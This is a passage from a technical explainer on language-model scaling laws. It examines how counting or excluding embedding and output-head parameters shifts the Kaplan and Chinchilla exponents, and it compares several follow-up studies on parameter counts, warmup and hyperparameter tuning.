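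Their tests support exponents near, but not always exactly, one third. When they left the exponents free on the Farseer data, excluding the 80 runs with the highest losses, which they considered undertrained, they obtained 0.30 ± 0.01 for model size and 0.349 ± 0.009 for data. The model-size exponent differs from one third by about three times its stated uncertainty. On the Chinchilla data, the exponent for width was 0.87 ± 0.06 instead of 1. These fits also assume that the effects of size and data add up. Fitting the Skaling formula, which doesn't make that assumption, to the Farseer runs gives a much smaller exponent.

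In the experiments with simplified language, the size exponent changed with the data, which is harder to reconcile with fixed exponents. But those models always had two layers, while the one-third rule assumes that depth grows with width. A direct test would be to train models of increasing width and depth on several kinds of text and compare the exponents of the reducible loss.

The 2020 experiments do not distinguish between the theories. If Liu and Gore are right, 0.076 is an average slope over a particular range of model sizes, and the slope should decline as models grow. If the exponent depends on the data, it should change with the training text. Kaplan and colleagues found similar exponents on other test collections, but they trained every model on WebText2, so those results do not show whether different training text would change the exponent.

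## Deciding which parameters to count

Including embeddings in the parameter count makes almost no difference for large models, but it multiplies the count by several hundred for the smallest models in the 2020 experiment.

### Why the 2020 law leaves out embeddings

Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against parameter count for models of different depths, both with and without embedding parameters. The models followed a single trend only when embedding parameters were excluded.

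The arithmetic shows why. The 2020 models had one embedding vector for each of 50,257 vocabulary items and one for each of 1,024 positions, so their embedding tables held 51,281 × width parameters:

| Layers × width | Non-embedding parameters | Embedding parameters | Embedding share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 8 | 768 | 0.41 million | 99.8% |
| 2 × 128 | 0.39 million | 6.6 million | 94% |
| 6 × 4,288 | 1.32 billion | 0.22 billion | 14% |
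| 48 × 1,600 | 1.47 billion | 0.08 billion | 5% |

Suppose a model of width 128 goes from two layers to six. Its non-embedding parameter count N triples, and the 2020 law predicts a loss about 8% lower. Its total parameter count rises by only 11%, because the embedding tables stay the same size. On a plot of loss against total parameters, the deeper model therefore seems to improve far more than an 11% increase can explain.

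Kaplan and colleagues took the cleaner trend as a sign that the embedding table could shrink without hurting performance. That is plausible at the input, where the model uses only one of the 50,257 vocabulary vectors at each position.

In the 2020 models, the embedding table also served as the output head, which scores every vocabulary item. Looking up a vector takes almost no computation, but the head multiplies the final vector by the whole table. In the model with two layers of width 128, that step takes about 16 times as many operations as the multiplications by all the attention and feed-forward weights. Kaplan and colleagues listed these operations but left them out of their estimate of training compute, C ≈ 6ND. The omission affects any rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data, but not L(N), which describes models trained close to convergence regardless of compute.

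### The effect on advice about model size

With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, while data grows only as about C^0.27, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." DeepMind's Chinchilla study put both exponents at about 0.50. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the 2020 exponents give a model about 155 times as large trained on 6 or 7 times as much data, while DeepMind's multiply both by about 32.

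Porian, Wortsman and colleagues write in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) that the 2020 rule influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models. DeepMind argued that such models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and its Chinchilla model outperformed larger models trained with a similar amount of compute. DeepMind suspected that the 2020 result arose because Kaplan's group had not adapted the learning-rate schedule to the length of each training run.

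Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the gap to the parameter count instead. Their argument starts with the geometry of a transformer. If all models have the same aspect ratio, N grows as the cube of the width, while the embedding table grows only in proportion to the width. The table therefore grows as the cube root of N. Fitting this relation to the shapes of DeepMind's models, which had 44 million to 16 billion parameters, gave

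N_T = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

Embeddings make up half of the total, N_T, when N is about 10 million, and they dominate in smaller models.

A simplified version of the argument shows how an exponent of 0.50 can turn into one near 0.73. Suppose DeepMind is right that training tokens, D, should grow in proportion to total parameters, N_T. In very small models nearly all parameters are embeddings, so the number of non-embedding parameters, N, grows roughly as N_T³. Non-embedding compute, 6ND, then grows as N_T³ × N_T = N_T⁴. The best N therefore grows as the 3/4 power of non-embedding compute, even though the best N_T grows as the 1/2 power of total compute.

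To cover the full range of model sizes in the 2020 study, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla loss formula to simulate training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion. They found the best model size for each amount of non-embedding compute and fitted a power law to the results. Its exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants and 0.78 with Epoch AI's corrected ones. The underlying relation is not an exact power law, because its local exponent changes with model size. With the corrected constants, the exponent is about 0.76 for the smallest models, almost 1 at around two million parameters, and close to 0.51 for very large models.

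They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted total parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings. Changes to the learning-rate schedule mattered less. With total parameters, four training schemes gave exponents from 0.46 to 0.58. Contrary to DeepMind's explanation, the scheme closest to DeepMind's gave a slightly higher exponent than the one closest to Kaplan's. But these models were tiny, and each had a context length of only 16 tokens.

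### Correcting the 2020 setup step by step

Porian and colleagues tested the explanation at roughly the scale of the 2020 experiment, with more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. Their 16 model shapes had 5 to 901 million parameters, a count that includes the output head but not the input embeddings. They first imitated the 2020 setup and then corrected one feature after another:

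| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 setup | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output head counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

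The last column gives the range over all compute budgets tested. The ratio should stay constant under the DeepMind rule, and it nearly does in the final setup.

Counting the head has a large effect because its share of the parameters varies so much with model size. Leaving it out removes 94% of the smallest model's parameters and 8% of the largest model's, so the error is far from a constant factor.

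In the 2020 setup, every model's learning rate rose over a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. That is more text than a small model should see in total when compute is scarce. Small models had to train for longer than was efficient to finish the warmup, which made the best model size look too small at low compute budgets and made it appear to grow too steeply with compute. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

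The final correction is mainly to the batch size, the amount of text processed per step. With about half a million tokens per step, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. The group therefore tuned the batch size, the learning rate and a setting that controls how the optimizer averages past gradients. It reached the DeepMind exponent with a constant learning rate, so that result does not require careful learning-rate decay, although decay does lower the loss.

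In both explanations, the count is the largest single cause, but they start from different versions of the 2020 result. Kaplan and colleagues measured a raw exponent of 0.88. They knew their batches were too large for small models, and their estimated correction lowered the exponent to 0.73. Pearce and Song attribute the corrected figure almost entirely to the count. Porian and colleagues explain the raw figure, and on their two datasets the count explains about 40% to 50% of the fall in the exponent from the first setup to the last. These shares might change if the corrections were applied in a different order.

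Porian and colleagues disagree with Pearce and Song mainly about warmup. When Porian's group kept the tuned optimizer but restored the old parameter count and the long warmup, they got an exponent of 0.72, close to the corrected 0.73. Their account therefore attributes part of the 0.73 to warmup, whereas Pearce and Song's simulation reaches 0.74 or more without any warmup effect. The simulation probably overstates the effect of the parameter count somewhat, because its smallest models are far below the range in which DeepMind fitted the formula, whereas Porian's group measured losses directly.

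The two groups also count different parameters. Pearce and Song include embeddings as part of what the model has learned, citing evidence that embedding vectors encode meaningful properties of words. Porian and colleagues include the output head because it requires computation, and leave out the input embedding table because it requires almost none. In practice the totals are similar, since the head and the table have the same number of weights.

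*On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports a third experiment, which supports the view that the exponents depend on which parameters are counted. It used two-layer transformers of different widths trained on ordinary text. With embeddings counted, the best model size and the best amount of data grew with compute at nearly the same rate. Without them, the exponents were 0.74 for parameters and 0.39 for data, compared with 0.73 and 0.27 in the 2020 paper. The agreement is only approximate, since the new exponents add up to 1.13, and they should add up to 1 if compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

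### How a bending curve can look straight

The choice of which parameters to count also affects L(N), the law for loss against model size. Pearce and Song examined the related question of how loss falls with training compute. They fitted a pure power law to their simulated data and got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, fairly close to the 0.057 that Kaplan's group found before correcting for batch size. They do not make the same calculation for L(N), but it requires only the Chinchilla formula and their relation between the two counts.

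To turn the local slope against total parameters, α × (L − E) / L, into one against non-embedding parameters, one multiplies it by the percentage growth in N_T for each 1% growth in N:

local slope = α × (L − E) / L × (N + 15,830 × N^(1/3)) / (N + 47,491 × N^(1/3))

DeepMind's original constants give:

| Non-embedding parameters | Total parameters | Reducible share of loss | Growth in total per 1% growth in N | Local slope |
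|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.48 million | 74% | 0.33% | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 2.3 million | 63% | 0.36% | 0.08 |
| 10 million | 20 million | 44% | 0.66% | 0.10 |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 17% | 0.97% | 0.06 |

Two opposing trends nearly cancel as models grow. The reducible share of the loss shrinks, which flattens the curve, while N and the total parameter count come to grow at the same rate, which steepens it. The average slope over the six orders of magnitude is 0.084, not far from Kaplan's 0.076. A straight line through the two ends of the curve misses it by at most about 3%, or about 18% if the axis shows total parameters instead.

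The agreement is even closer with the 2020 models' larger vocabulary. If we assume an aspect ratio of 40 and include the position table, the coefficient in the relation rises from 47,491 to about 76,600, and the average slope falls to 0.075. This close match is partly luck, because the loss constants still come from DeepMind's text and tokenizer.

The calculation is weaker for the smallest models. The first three rows of the table cover models smaller than any in DeepMind's study. The relation between the counts also assumes a constant aspect ratio, which is impossible at the smallest sizes. With 1,000 non-embedding parameters and a ratio of about 40, a model would have less than half a layer.

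The comparison of depths that led Kaplan's group to exclude embeddings raises a more basic objection to using the total count. Going from two layers to six at width 128 barely changes that count, so the Chinchilla formula predicts that loss will fall by only about 2%. The 2020 law predicts 8%, and the measured losses of models with different depths followed the non-embedding count. The total count therefore predicts loss poorly when only depth changes, though it may work well for models whose width and depth grow together.

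The calculation makes it plausible, though not certain, that the 2020 line is straight in large part because its parameter count excludes embeddings. It also implies that the cancellation ends at about a billion parameters, roughly where the 2020 data stop. Above that size, the counts with and without embeddings are nearly equal, so the difference between them no longer offsets the shrinking reducible share of the loss.

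### Evidence for other counts

Pearce and Song recommend that future studies count total parameters, including embeddings. The strongest evidence for excluding embeddings comes from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who released the Farseer training runs. In *Predictable Scale*, they fitted their loss formula once with embeddings in the parameter count and once without. The models in the fit had 0.2 to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, and embeddings (including the output head) made up 40% of the total in the smallest and 6% in the largest. Both versions fitted these models well. When the group extended the curves to a model with 25.1 billion parameters, the version that counted embeddings had an error of 0.029, more than four times the error of the version that excluded them.

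This result supports using Kaplan's count to predict the loss of larger models, and it comes from models closer to practical size than those in the other studies. But it rests on a single large model and one formula, whose shape the group appears to have chosen using non-embedding counts. It also doesn't contradict the finding about compute, because a count that leaves out the head can predict loss well and still misstate the compute needed to train a small model.

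DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reached a similar conclusion in 2024. According to Porian and colleagues, it compared three definitions of model size, and the one that gave the best predictions at large scale included the computation for attention but ignored the output head.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the choice of which parameters to count matters little. They compared six counts, which differed in whether they included the input table, the output head and the computation for attention. All six gave reasonable laws when fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked on models of up to 268 million.

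Tuning mattered much more. The group varied how many combinations of settings, such as learning rate and batch size, it tried for each model size. No clear law appeared with 4 or 16 combinations. The law was visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. Small models need this tuning most, since 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss for the 4-million-parameter model, compared with 28.1% for the 134-million-parameter one. The 2020 experiment set most learning rates by a formula and used one batch size for most runs, so it may have overstated the losses of its smallest models and made its line too steep at that end.

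This result is compatible with the earlier ones because the studies tested different things. Lourie and colleagues found that several ways of counting parameters can each give a law that fits and extrapolates, even though the exponents differ. Pearce and Song and Porian and colleagues found that the exponent for the best model size changes with the count. Anyone comparing exponents between studies still has to check that the studies counted parameters the same way.

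None of these comparisons directly shows how much embedding parameters lower the loss, because the embedding tables always grew with the rest of the model. A small experiment could isolate their effect by giving a two-layer model of width 128 separate input and output tables instead of a shared one. This would almost double its total parameters without changing N or the tokenizer. The 2020 law predicts no improvement, while the Chinchilla formula, extrapolated well below its fitted range, predicts a loss about 0.4 nats lower.
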